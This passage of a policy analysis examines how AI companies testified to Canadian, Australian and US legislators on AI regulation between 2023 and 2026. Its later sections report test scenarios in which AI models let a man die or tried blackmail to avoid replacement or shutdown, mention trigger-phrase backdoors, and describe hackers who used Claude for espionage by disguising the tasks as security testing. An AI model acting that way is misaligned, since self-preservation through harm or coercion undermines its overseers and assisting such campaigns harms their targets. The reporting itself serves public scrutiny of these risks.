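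- Developers of the most capable systems would have to register them with the government and report on their safety as soon as the act passed.
- The list of high-impact systems would include threats to national security, such as models that could help people to design weapons or cyberattacks.
- Developers would have to show that a system was safe before they finished training it, as well as before they released it.

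Bengio suggested that the register start with models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which regulators could adjust later. When Perkins raised computing power with the companies, Microsoft's John Weigelt advised against using it as the measure because small models were becoming powerful, and said the law should be based on what a model can do. Altman had told the US Senate much the same in May 2023, though he accepted that computing power was the easier measure to use.

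Perkins told both panels about a seafood company in his constituency that was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams. He feared that the rules for general-purpose systems would apply to it. Bengio defended those rules, arguing that general-purpose systems could do the most damage if misused and that stricter oversight would encourage developers to build specialised systems, which are usually safer. Foster and Craig told Perkins that the general-purpose category was too broad. Neither questioned his example, although it supported Bengio's argument better than theirs because a system that sorts shellfish is highly specialised.

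The sharpest conflict was over the word "harm". Google and Meta wanted the act to apply only above a threshold of material harm. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, wanted a wider definition that included harm to groups and to democracy. In his example, an applicant rejected by a biased hiring system can rarely prove that bias cost them the job, but comparing many applicants may show that the system disadvantages a group. A threshold based on harm to individuals could miss this. Cofone also wanted people to be able to sue for compensation, which none of the companies proposed.

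Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, wanted a commissioner independent of the industry department, which would otherwise both promote and police AI. Two days later, Curran agreed that the commissioner should report to Parliament.

The researchers had no products to defend, but some had close ties to the government whose bill they supported. Bengio co-chaired the government's advisory council on AI. Elissa Strome, who also urged MPs to act quickly, sat on the same council and directed the national AI strategy at a research institute. The bill also had critics outside the four companies. In November 2023 a witness told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (2023) that AIDA was "fundamentally flawed", partly because it did not define a high-impact system. In April 2024 a joint letter asked Champagne to send the act back and complained that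 the committee was rushing its study.

### The end of the bill

The bill was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and the governor general prorogued Parliament on his advice. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session, and unfinished government bills normally lapse with it, so AIDA ended without a final vote.

Mark Carney's Liberals won the election in April 2025, and Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI. Solomon said the government would put more emphasis on the economic benefits of AI and less on warnings and regulation. The Trudeau government had launched an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 to study the risks of advanced systems, but the institute could not impose duties on developers. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology began a new study of AI in March 2026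 (*Evidence, Number 027*, 2026).

### Australian questions about training data

Australia's Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. The committee received 245 public submissions and held six hearings, according to the Senate's *Introduction and background*. Senators asked Amazon, Google and Meta where they got their training data. All three said they used publicly available information and that website owners could block the collection with a robots.txt file, which Google and Meta had recommended to the House of Lords.

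Australian senators also asked the companies whether private information about users of their other services went into AI models. *Regulating the AI industry in Australia*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report, describes the replies as "largely opaque".

Matt Levey of Amazon confirmed that the company used a "limited number" of recordings from its Alexa home devices to improve the service. Asked about Kindle, Audible and Prime Video, Amazon said that it did not disclose specific sources of training data. Tulsee Doshi of Google said that the company did not use business customers' data without their permission. The committee then sent Google a list of 28 products and asked which had supplied user data for training. Google replied that it trained only on publicly available data, without saying which of the 28 products held material it considered public. Taken literally, the reply ruled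 out private emails.

Meta's Melinda Claybaugh appeared before an Australian committee on 11 September 2024. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, put it to her that Meta had taken every public photo and text posted on Facebook and Instagram since 2007, unless the user had made it private. "Correct," she replied, as quoted in InnovationAus' *Meta admits scraping Australian users’ posts to train AI*. Meta let Europeans opt out but not Australians, because Australian law did not require it to. Since Meta already had a working opt-out and chose not to offer it to Australians, this was strong evidence against relying on voluntary protection.

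Meta said that it did not train on the accounts of people under 18. It did not answer when the committee asked about pictures that parents had posted of their children, or about posts by users who had since become adults. It also left open whether it used messages from WhatsApp and Messenger. Senators asked how someone posting in 2007 could have knowingly agreed to let their posts train a technology that did not yet exist. Claybaugh said she could not speak to what people did or did not know.

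The Australian committee sent its questions in writing after the hearings, and the companies left many of them unanswered. A company may have legitimate reasons for keeping some of this information secret, such as protecting its methods from competitors. A witness at a hearing may also not know the answer, as Meta's Rob Sherman had told the Lords about copyright, but the companies could consult any employee before replying in writing.

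### A recommended law and the government's decision

In September 2024, while the inquiry was under way, the Australian government consulted on ten proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, which would cover testing, transparency and accountability. It offered three ways to introduce them: changes to existing laws, a framework law that would amend others, or a new AI act for the whole economy.

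The committee, chaired by a member of the governing Labor Party, chose the strongest option in its final report of 26 November. It mainly recommended "new, whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" on high-risk uses, with a list of examples that regulators could go beyond, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. The law would treat general-purpose models from Meta, Google and OpenAI as high-risk, according to AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright ‘pirates’*. The committee also wanted developers to license and pay for copyrighted work.

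Two senators from the opposition Coalition, McGrath and Reynolds, dissented. In their *Dissenting report*, they accepted that AI was one of the century's greatest policy challenges, but wanted safeguards that did not limit its opportunities. The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock added their own proposals.

The Senate expects a government to respond to a committee report within three months, but this response took 16. In December 2025, before responding, the government published a National AI Plan that relied mainly on existing laws. In its formal reply, the Australian Government (2026) said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It gave A$29.8 million over four years to a new AI Safety Institute, which would test frontier models and advise regulators but would not be a regulator itself. No dedicated law therefore made the ten guardrails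 mandatory. However, the government also ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining, which the companies might have wanted.

### How much the testimony mattered

The companies were most specific when a draft clause threatened their business. Meta identified the amendment that would affect its news feeds, and Microsoft offered MPs a law firm's comparison with 11 examples of AIDA going further than the EU. They spoke much more generally about the law they would accept. Google's Jeanette Patell told the Canadian committee that AI was too important not to regulate well, the same line a Google DeepMind executive had used in the Lords. The companies promised the committee written amendments, but the most complete drafting read aloud in the two February sessions was Cofone's proposed new definition of personal information.

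In Australia the companies could explain in detail what regulation would cost them, but would not say what data they had used, which only they knew. Legislators needed both to judge whether a rule was worthwhile.

The companies probably had some influence on the Canadian draft. Foster thought that the separate duties for developers and deployers, which Champagne had added, reflected Amazon's comments. But the bill lapsed because the prime minister resigned, and there is no sign that the companies' testimony contributed. Their objections may have slowed the committee's work, but the government also slowed it by introducing the bill without its central definition and proposing major amendments more than a year later.

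In Australia, the companies' testimony seems to have backfired with the committee, which criticised their answers and recommended the kind of law the industry least wanted. The government's later decision was closer to the position of DIGI, a trade group that includes Google and Meta and had asked for existing laws to come first. But ministers could have reached that decision without hearing from any AI company. Australia's human rights commissioner and the public broadcaster SBS had given the committee similar advice, and the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had also recommended against rules stricter than those in other countries.

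## May 2025: OpenAI and Microsoft before the Senate Commerce Committee

Sam Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had proposed licences for advanced AI. He testified to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) quotes its chair, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, as wanting to "remove restraints on the AI supply chain".

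Brad Smith of Microsoft also testified, as did the heads of two companies that supply AI developers: Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out data centres full of AI chips. In the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Intrator puts CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI at nearly $12 billion, and Smith says that Microsoft worked with OpenAI, AMD and CoreWeave.

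The 2025 panel included no academic who wanted stronger rules, so any challenge had to come from the senators. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and Smith each testified to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside at least one such academic.

### A question about prior approval

Cruz told the witnesses that "standards" was often a code word for regulations, and that European standards for the internet had killed the continent's tech industry. He asked how harmful it would be to "winning the race for AI" if America went "down the road of the EU" and created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI."

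"I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied.

The licence that Altman had recommended in May 2023 was a form of prior approval. Cruz had called such a process heavy-handed, and few executives would defend it after that, but Altman could have said that he still favoured a lighter version. Instead he said that AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data, and that America would lose influence if rules held back any of them. His examples were limits on training data, obstacles to building infrastructure and a lack of American chip factories, which have little to do with approving a finished model.

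Altman gave a more relevant example later, when Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked what had gone wrong in Europe. He said OpenAI joked internally about announcing a great new product "not available in the EU", because of the long process required before releasing a model there. He expected Europeans to wait months longer than others for services he considered quite safe.

Cruz's question contained two mistakes that no witness corrected. He said California's S.B. 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the state legislature passed it in 2024 and the governor vetoed it. The second mistake concerned the EU's AI Act, which does not require developers to get a government licence for a general-purpose model. Developers must document the model and, if it is among the most capable, assess its risks and report serious incidents.

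Su and Smith said they agreed with Altman. Smith also warned against "preapproval requirements", including those imposed by states, which he said would slow innovation. In September 2023 he had compared an AI licence to the certificate that Boeing needs before an airline can fly a new plane.

Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, then said that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style preapproval, and asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough. Altman said it was not, and that some policy was good but could easily go too far. He then compared AI to air travel, in which passengers trust that a plane is safe without testing it themselves. Passengers can trust planes partly because a regulator must approve them, so the comparison supported Smith's old position better than Altman's new one.

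Smith told John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, that OpenAI and Microsoft already had a joint safety board that decided whether OpenAI's models were safe to deploy in Microsoft's products. The companies therefore accepted that someone should be able to stop a release, but they objected to giving the government that power.

### The two executives' positions compared

The table compares what Altman and Smith told senators in 2023 with what they said in 2025, both at the hearing and in their written answers. Smith's 2023 positions include parts of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which he had endorsed.

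| Subject | Altman, 2023 | Altman, 2025 | Smith, 2023 | Smith, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A new agency should license the most capable future models | Prior approval would be "disastrous" | Licences to deploy advanced models and to run the data centres behind them | Avoid preapproval; the federal government could lead on "pre-release reviews" |
| Standards | The agency should set them, with specific tests | Industry should work them out first; government could then adopt them | An independent body should oversee developers | Industry should develop them, with an active role for NIST |
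| Testing | Required before release, with independent audits | Outside testing is important; voluntary work with government is a good model | Required before release | NIST should help to establish which tests are scientifically valid |
| Liability | A new framework should divide responsibility | No general proposal; supported legal protection against deepfakes | Regulators and injured people could take companies to court | No general proposal; some deepfakes should be illegal |
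| State law | Not part of his three-part proposal | One light federal framework instead of 50 sets of rules | State attorneys general could help enforce federal rules | The federal government should lead |

Altman's position changed more than Smith's. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether the country needed NIST, the federal standards agency, to set standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He told Cruz he was nervous about setting standards too early, because industry was quickly working out the right ones.

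Smith still saw a substantial role for government. He told Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, that because Congress had never passed a national privacy law and Europe had passed two, most sizeable American companies followed European privacy rules even in the US. He said the US needed some model of its own to offer the world, and that "you cannot be in the game if you do nothing". In a written answer to Cantwell, he said that even companies lacked agreed ways to identify the most likely AI risks and test for them. He suggested that NIST assess the evaluations themselves. Amodei had made much the same case for better measurement in July 2023.

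Smith did not explain what he meant by "pre-release reviews," and Cruz closed the hearing without asking. Smith may have meant that officials would examine a model and report their findings, without power to block its release. That would be consistent with his warning to Cruz about preapproval, and close to the bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced that September.

Altman still praised outside testers, who he said had found problems that OpenAI had missed. But Hickenlooper had asked him only about evaluations "done voluntarily", whereas the audits Altman proposed in 2023 would have been part of a licensing system. As in 2023, Smith wanted to allow exports of advanced chips to foreign data centres if a trusted provider ran them securely.

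### What the companies wanted from Congress

The executives talked much more about what they wanted government to help them build than about AI rules. Altman's prepared statement contains the line "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it." The day before the hearing, he had visited the site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI and its partners were building the first part of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. He told Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, that the cost of AI would eventually converge on the cost of energy.

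Smith made the most specific request, which concerned permits and the supply of electricians. He said Microsoft had 872 permit applications in more than 40 countries when he last checked. In the US, he said, state and local permits usually took six to nine months, but a federal wetlands permit from the Army Corps of Engineers often took 18 to 24 months. He also estimated that the country would need to recruit and train half a million electricians over the next decade. Congress could act on both issues without deciding anything about the safety of AI models.

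John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, worried that data centres would raise household electricity bills. Smith promised that Microsoft would add as much electricity to the grid as it used and would pay for the improvements it needed. He said the company had proposed a rate increase on itself in Wisconsin. OpenAI made a weaker commitment in its written answer to Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, saying it intended to work with utilities and local governments so that its costs did not "unfairly burden" other customers.

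All four witnesses wanted looser rules on exports. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped the number of advanced chips that many countries could buy. Smith's written statement lists Switzerland, Poland, India and Israel among those countries. He argued that the country whose technology the rest of the world adopted would win the race, since 78% of people live in neither the US nor China. He wanted to drop the caps but keep security standards, with checks to stop China's army from using the chips and a ban on uses such as designing a biological weapon. Su asked for simple rules that were easy to follow and enforce.

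Altman warned that American developers would fall behind if they could not train on the same material as their foreign rivals. Schatz replied that this material was other people's intellectual property, and suggested that the companies wanted "to pay as little as possible" for it. Smith answered, "You had me until the last sentence," and then cited copyright law's distinction between expression and ideas.

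Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked Altman to imagine a patchwork of state rules. According to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, Altman said it would be "quite bad", because he could not see how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets of regulation. He wanted one light federal framework. Lummis asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody did. Intrator added that CoreWeave might build an expensive data centre in a state whose rules later prevented the company from making full use of it.

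These concerns were reasonable, especially the concern that states would define the same activity differently. But most states had not regulated frontier models, and none of the witnesses named a state law that had stopped them from releasing one.

### Why the positions changed

Altman gave the senators one reason, telling Schatz that he had become more afraid that regulation could go too far as he had "learned more about how the world works". He did not say what he had learned, though his story about delays in Europe may have been part of it.

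By the criteria Altman gave the Senate in 2023, the case for a licence had become stronger by May 2025. He had wanted licences for systems closer to AGI, and in his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he was confident that OpenAI would reach AGI before President Trump left office. He had also told Ossoff that a licence might apply to models that could help create new biological agents. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

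Politics had changed too. Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the next day Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate. At the hearing, Altman said that Cruz's opening remarks had inspired him to go off script, and added, "I do not want to live in Europe either." In 2023 he had also given an influential Republican the answer that the question invited, readily agreeing when Lindsey Graham asked whether AI tools should need a licence. Smith's written statement praises three of Trump's recent executive orders.

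But the new administration can't explain the whole change. Altman had already dropped the agency and the audits in his written answers of June 2023. OpenAI opposed S.B. 1047 in August 2024, while Biden was still president, and argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Politics explains how strongly Altman spoke in 2025 better than it explains his view of state laws.

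Competition with China was the reason the executives gave most often. The Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised many people in January 2025 with a cheap and capable open-weight model. If the American lead was only about six months, as Lummis said, a three-month approval process would use up half of it, but nobody at the hearing estimated how long approval would take. Altman told Cruz that DeepSeek was "not a huge deal". In 2023 he had recommended creating an agency, even though he warned that it could slow American companies while China advanced.

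Both of Altman's positions fit OpenAI's commercial interest. His 2023 proposal would have cost the company little at first because it covered only future models, but by 2025 those models were its next products. More than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, strong rivals were releasing models every few months, and OpenAI was still losing money while raising very large sums for data centres. Delaying a release would have cost it much more than in 2023. Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, had a similar reason to change its position.

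This doesn't prove that either man was insincere, because people often come to believe what suits their employer. Nor does it explain every difference between companies, since the following month Amodei, whose company also sold frontier models, publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Still, OpenAI's business position alone was a fairly good predictor of Altman's advice in each year, whereas the evidence about the models' abilities alone would have suggested the opposite advice.

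### How the senators responded

*Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as "largely friendly and deferential". Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that he slept better knowing the witnesses were "behind the wheel", then asked each of them what they needed from government in five words or fewer. Cantwell disagreed with Cruz about standards and research funding but accepted his idea of a race. She said, "Let us allow these people to do what they do best."

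No senator reminded Altman during the hearing that he had once asked for licences. Reporters noticed the change in his position, and Tech Policy Press wrote about it the next day. Altman mentioned his 2023 appearance only to describe how much ChatGPT had grown and how AI had changed programmers' work. Klobuchar, who had questioned him in 2023, asked whether regulation should depend on risk, and he said that made a lot of sense. She recalled some of Smith's earlier testimony to the Judiciary Committee, but it was about payments to newspapers.

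Cruz came closest to raising the subject. In his opening statement he complained, without naming anyone, that some colleagues wanted a testing regime and official guidance for AI, and that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. A senator who favoured licences could have used the 2023 testimony to embarrass Altman, but Cruz wanted the new answer and had little reason to question it.

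Markey was more confrontational. He said Altman had recently spoken against privacy regulation for AI and wanted government to respond quickly as problems emerged. Markey objected that biased algorithms were already harming people who applied for mortgages and jobs. Altman and Smith agreed that algorithms could discriminate. Markey spent most of his remaining time promoting his own bill but did not ask whether they would support it.

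Schatz asked harder questions in writing. Three days before the hearing, OpenAI had announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit. Schatz quoted Altman's 2017 statement that OpenAI did not want to make decisions to benefit shareholders, mentioned Altman's earlier Senate testimony about the safeguards in the company's structure, and asked what would prevent the company from drifting away from its mission. Altman answered that the nonprofit would control the new corporation and that both would have the same mission.

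Schatz also asked whether OpenAI still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden White House. Altman replied that the company "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent AI, but he did not say whether it still maintained those commitments. He was more direct about separate commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul, saying that OpenAI remained committed to fulfilling them. The difference may only reflect how the answers were drafted, but a company that wants legislators to rely on its promises should be able to say which ones still apply.

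Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, complained that there was almost no mention of catastrophic risk. The transcript largely supports him. Smith mentioned biological and nuclear weapons when discussing export conditions, and Fetterman asked Altman about the "singularity", a point at which AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Altman called for "humility and some caution" but suggested no policy. Nobody asked about the tests of biological risk that had dominated Amodei's hearing. Carvao (2025), in *And Now What*, was more positive. He thought Cruz's comments were mostly political rhetoric but that the discussion showed "an increasing degree of maturity".

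### The ten-year moratorium

In his final question, Cruz asked whether the witnesses would support a "10 year learning period" on comprehensive state AI regulation, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that one light federal approach sounded great. Su wanted an "aligned federal approach with really thoughtful regulation", and Intrator agreed with both. Smith said it would help to give the country time and let the federal government lead, though many details remained to be worked out.

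Three days later, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed a ten-year moratorium as part of a large budget bill. It would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing most laws that specifically regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The executives had asked for one set of national rules instead of 50 state ones, but the moratorium would have blocked the state rules without creating national ones.

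The hearing is very unlikely to have produced the proposal, given the short interval between them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had called for a "learning period" moratorium in 2024. In March 2025 OpenAI had suggested to the White House that developers who cooperated voluntarily with the federal government should get relief from state AI laws. Other policies the witnesses supported were also under way before they testified.

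| Policy | Before the hearing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the AI Diffusion Rule | Trump had confirmed that he planned to rescind it | The Commerce Department announced its repeal on 13 May |
| Pausing state AI laws | Thierer and OpenAI had made related proposals | House Republicans published a moratorium on 11 May |
| AI Action Plan | Trump had ordered it in January, and companies sent comments in March | The White House published it on 23 July |
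| Cruz's "regulatory sandbox" | Cruz had already planned the bill he announced in his opening statement | He introduced it in September |

The testimony probably helped Cruz argue for preemption more than it shaped the policy. He could say that the heads of leading AI companies had warned senators about a patchwork of state laws, and that none had defended it.

Cruz had compared his approach to the 1998 law on internet taxes, which he described as a ten-year moratorium. That law originally lasted three years, and Congress extended it several times. It stopped states from taxing internet access, which is much narrower than stopping them from regulating a technology. A shorter pause with a review date would have been closer to the precedent.

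On 22 May, the House passed the budget bill, including the moratorium, by one vote. In the Senate, Cruz had to tie the moratorium to the budget, because the procedure that let Republicans pass the bill with a simple majority did not allow unrelated policy. His version required states to pause their AI laws to receive a share of certain federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress to oppose a moratorium.

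Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was especially important to the outcome. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. She briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year moratorium with exceptions for child safety and for people's voices and images, but then withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the vote against it.

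Senators agreed less than the margin suggests, because Cruz and other supporters of preemption voted with Blackburn once they knew they had lost. The result still shows the limits of the companies' influence. Four executives had all told Cruz's committee that they wanted federal leadership, and within eight weeks even Cruz had voted to remove the moratorium.

### Preemption after the vote

The White House then tried to discourage state AI laws without an act of Congress. *Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte* dates its strategy, "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan", to 23 July 2025. The plan included much that the witnesses had requested, such as faster permits for data centres, training for electricians and support for exporting American AI. It recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, but that the federal government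 not interfere with prudent state laws that did not unduly restrict innovation.

A Commerce subcommittee discussed the plan at a hearing on 10 September, the record of which was published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026). That day Cruz introduced his sandbox bill, which would let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal regulations that got in the way of AI products. The bill did not cover state regulations, so it would not have solved the problem Lummis and Altman had discussed. Later that month California passed a narrower successor to S.B. 1047. The new law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

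Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill late in 2025 and failed again. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. He asked for a legislative proposal for a national framework that would leave states some powers, including over child safety.

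An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and there was no general federal AI statute. The order could still influence states that feared a lawsuit or the loss of funding, but Congress would have to pass the single national framework Altman wanted.

Congress had not enacted one by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that none of the three major proposals to regulate frontier AI would override stronger state laws. Democrats were due to take control of both houses in January 2027, though Trump could veto their bills. The companies' bargaining position had weakened since May 2025. Cruz had offered them relief from state rules with no federal rules in return, while the leading bills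 of late 2026 would add federal rules and leave stricter state ones in force.

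## 2025: Anthropic before House committees on China and cybersecurity

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, like the senators who questioned Altman and Smith in May 2025, saw AI as a race with China. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, accepted that view when he testified on 25 June and used it to argue for safety. He called winning the race "a necessary but not sufficient achievement" (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He appeared with Thomas Mahnken, who ran a defence think tank, and Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

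### Powerful AI by early 2027

Clark wrote that powerful AI, which he compared to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", could be built by late 2026 or early 2027. His forecast was about AI's abilities in general, whereas Amodei's 2023 forecast covered only the danger of biology being misused.

Clark sounded more certain under questioning. He told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that the end of 2026 "is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive" (House Select Committee on China, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, transcript, 2025). No member asked whether he meant that the technology could be built by then or that Anthropic expected it by then. By early December 2026, AI systems were far more capable than when Clark spoke, but he had given the committee no test for deciding whether they counted as a country of geniuses.

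### Safety and speed

Clark said that people could misuse AI and that AI systems could do things their developers did not intend. He said American companies could manage both risks through testing and safeguards, but the US could not make Chinese companies do the same.

Clark's evidence was Anthropic's own tests of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 24 questions about biological weapons that experts rated as concerning, the updated R1 refused four, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. R1 was clearly worse, but Claude still answered about half the questions. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, later wrote to Clark that Claude consistently refused such requests. In his written answers of September 2025, Clark repeated the figures without pointing out that they contradict her.

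Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, thought safety and speed conflicted. Clark replied that carmakers had expanded their market by competing on airbags and seat belts, and that Anthropic had so far seen no trade-off in AI either. Businesses will plausibly pay more for a reliable model. But US law eventually required both seat belts and airbags, so the comparison also supports compulsory rules.

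Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require third-party checks, even if the third party only verified that a company met its own standards. Clark said the question showed the difficulty of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible", which suggests that he saw a trade-off. He thought it was "too early" to decide, and that government and industry should first agree on the tests, ideally within a year.

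On that timetable, Congress would start to consider compulsory testing about six months before powerful AI might arrive. Clark had told another member that it was hard to emphasise how little time there was to act. Amodei had asked Congress to require the tests in 2023, when they were less developed.

### What Clark asked for

Clark wanted stronger controls on advanced chip exports to China and more federal capacity to test models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute. He also told LaHood that the country needed a federal framework, which could be based on transparency and better security at AI companies. He feared that without one, an accident would lead to extreme overregulation.

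Clark disagreed with Altman on state laws. The Senate was about to vote on the ten-year moratorium, and Clark told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, that without a federal framework "we should retain optionality to do something at the State level."

Some of his requests would have brought Anthropic business. He proposed giving every federal employee an AI assistant and letting agencies buy directly from AI companies. He mentioned that all 18 US intelligence agencies already used a version of Claude. The testing he recommended also suited Anthropic, because the company's voluntary agreement with the government let it release a model whatever the tests found.

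Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, asked how Anthropic managed potential conflicts of interest, given that some of its senior staff had worked in the Biden administration or at the funder Open Philanthropy. Clark answered that the company had a simple goal, to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". He didn't explain how Anthropic managed conflicts, and Hinson moved on to Beall.

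### Members who asked about loss of control

Two Democrats and two Republicans raised the possibility that people could lose control of AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and announced a bill requiring artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values. He asked Clark about an Anthropic experiment in which an AI called Alex let a man die to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models sometimes took such actions in extreme test scenarios, and answered "Correct" when Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes or no.

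Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry about a test in which Claude tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to shut it down. Clark said no, because American AI companies did this research and published it. But publishing a fault does not fix it, and companies could stop publishing at any time. Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better after Clark explained that a developer could train a model to behave normally until it received a trigger phrase, and that an Anthropic team would need about a month to test a model for this.

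Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was concerned about AI that could do its own research and development. Clark said that if a system very occasionally tried blackmail, nobody would want it to design its own successor. Beall called automated research the red line where the danger starts. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone, but she ran out of time and requested written answers.

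Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who called this the most "AGI-serious" discussion in the history of Congress. Bengio and Russell had arguably gone deeper as witnesses in July 2023, but in 2025 the legislators raised the subject themselves. Beall wanted a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and possibly a narrow dialogue with China. Clark supported more government testing but did not say what should happen if a model failed.

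### A hacking campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report on hackers who had used Claude to attack other organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Two subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee arranged a hearing for 17 December. The committee had asked for Amodei, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025), but Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who led the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

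Graham testified under oath. The official record, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), contains his account of what happened:

- The hackers targeted about 30 foreign governments and global companies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.
- Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, equivalent to a team of ten people under one human manager.
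- The hackers hid the purpose of the work from Claude, partly by presenting it as legitimate security testing.
- Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

Graham also wrote in his statement that Claude often invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so people had to check its claims. He added that a human still had to approve the main steps and that the methods were not new. He left the invented results out of his spoken summary.

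Some members took the attack to be more autonomous, or more clearly aimed at America, than Graham's evidence showed. Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican, said such campaigns now needed little or no human involvement. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, described the campaign as an attack on US organisations. Some of the global companies may have been American, but Graham did not say so and no member asked him.

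### What outside researchers doubted

Security researchers had already criticised the report for its lack of evidence. Companies that discover an attack often publish technical traces of it so that others can check their own systems and test the attribution, but Anthropic published none. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes one consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". In heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card calls it a marketing stunt.

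Dan Tentler, founder of a security company, asked why Claude would do what the attackers wanted 90% of the time when other users struggled to get such results, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Graham's account of the deception partly explains this. The hackers also divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless. But only Anthropic had the full logs, so outsiders could not check the 80 to 90% figure.

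*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that other critics thought AI agents could not yet complete long tasks without human help, or do much that older hacking tools could not. Later evidence has weakened their case. Michael Coates, an investor in cybersecurity companies who testified beside Graham, cited new research in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers on a live network. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

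Better models make Anthropic's account more plausible, but they are not evidence of what the hackers did in September 2025 or who they were. Graham based the attribution on the hackers' network, choice of targets and working hours, which matched Chinese lunch breaks and holidays. China's Foreign Ministry said the country did not support hacking. Graham said Anthropic had privately shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI companies. That would help those companies defend themselves, but the public still had to trust Anthropic.

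Yann LeCun of Meta told Senator Chris Murphy, who had expressed alarm at the report, that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". No member at the December hearing mentioned the criticism. Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks, which was a fair question but assumed the rest of the account was right.

### Four witnesses with something to sell

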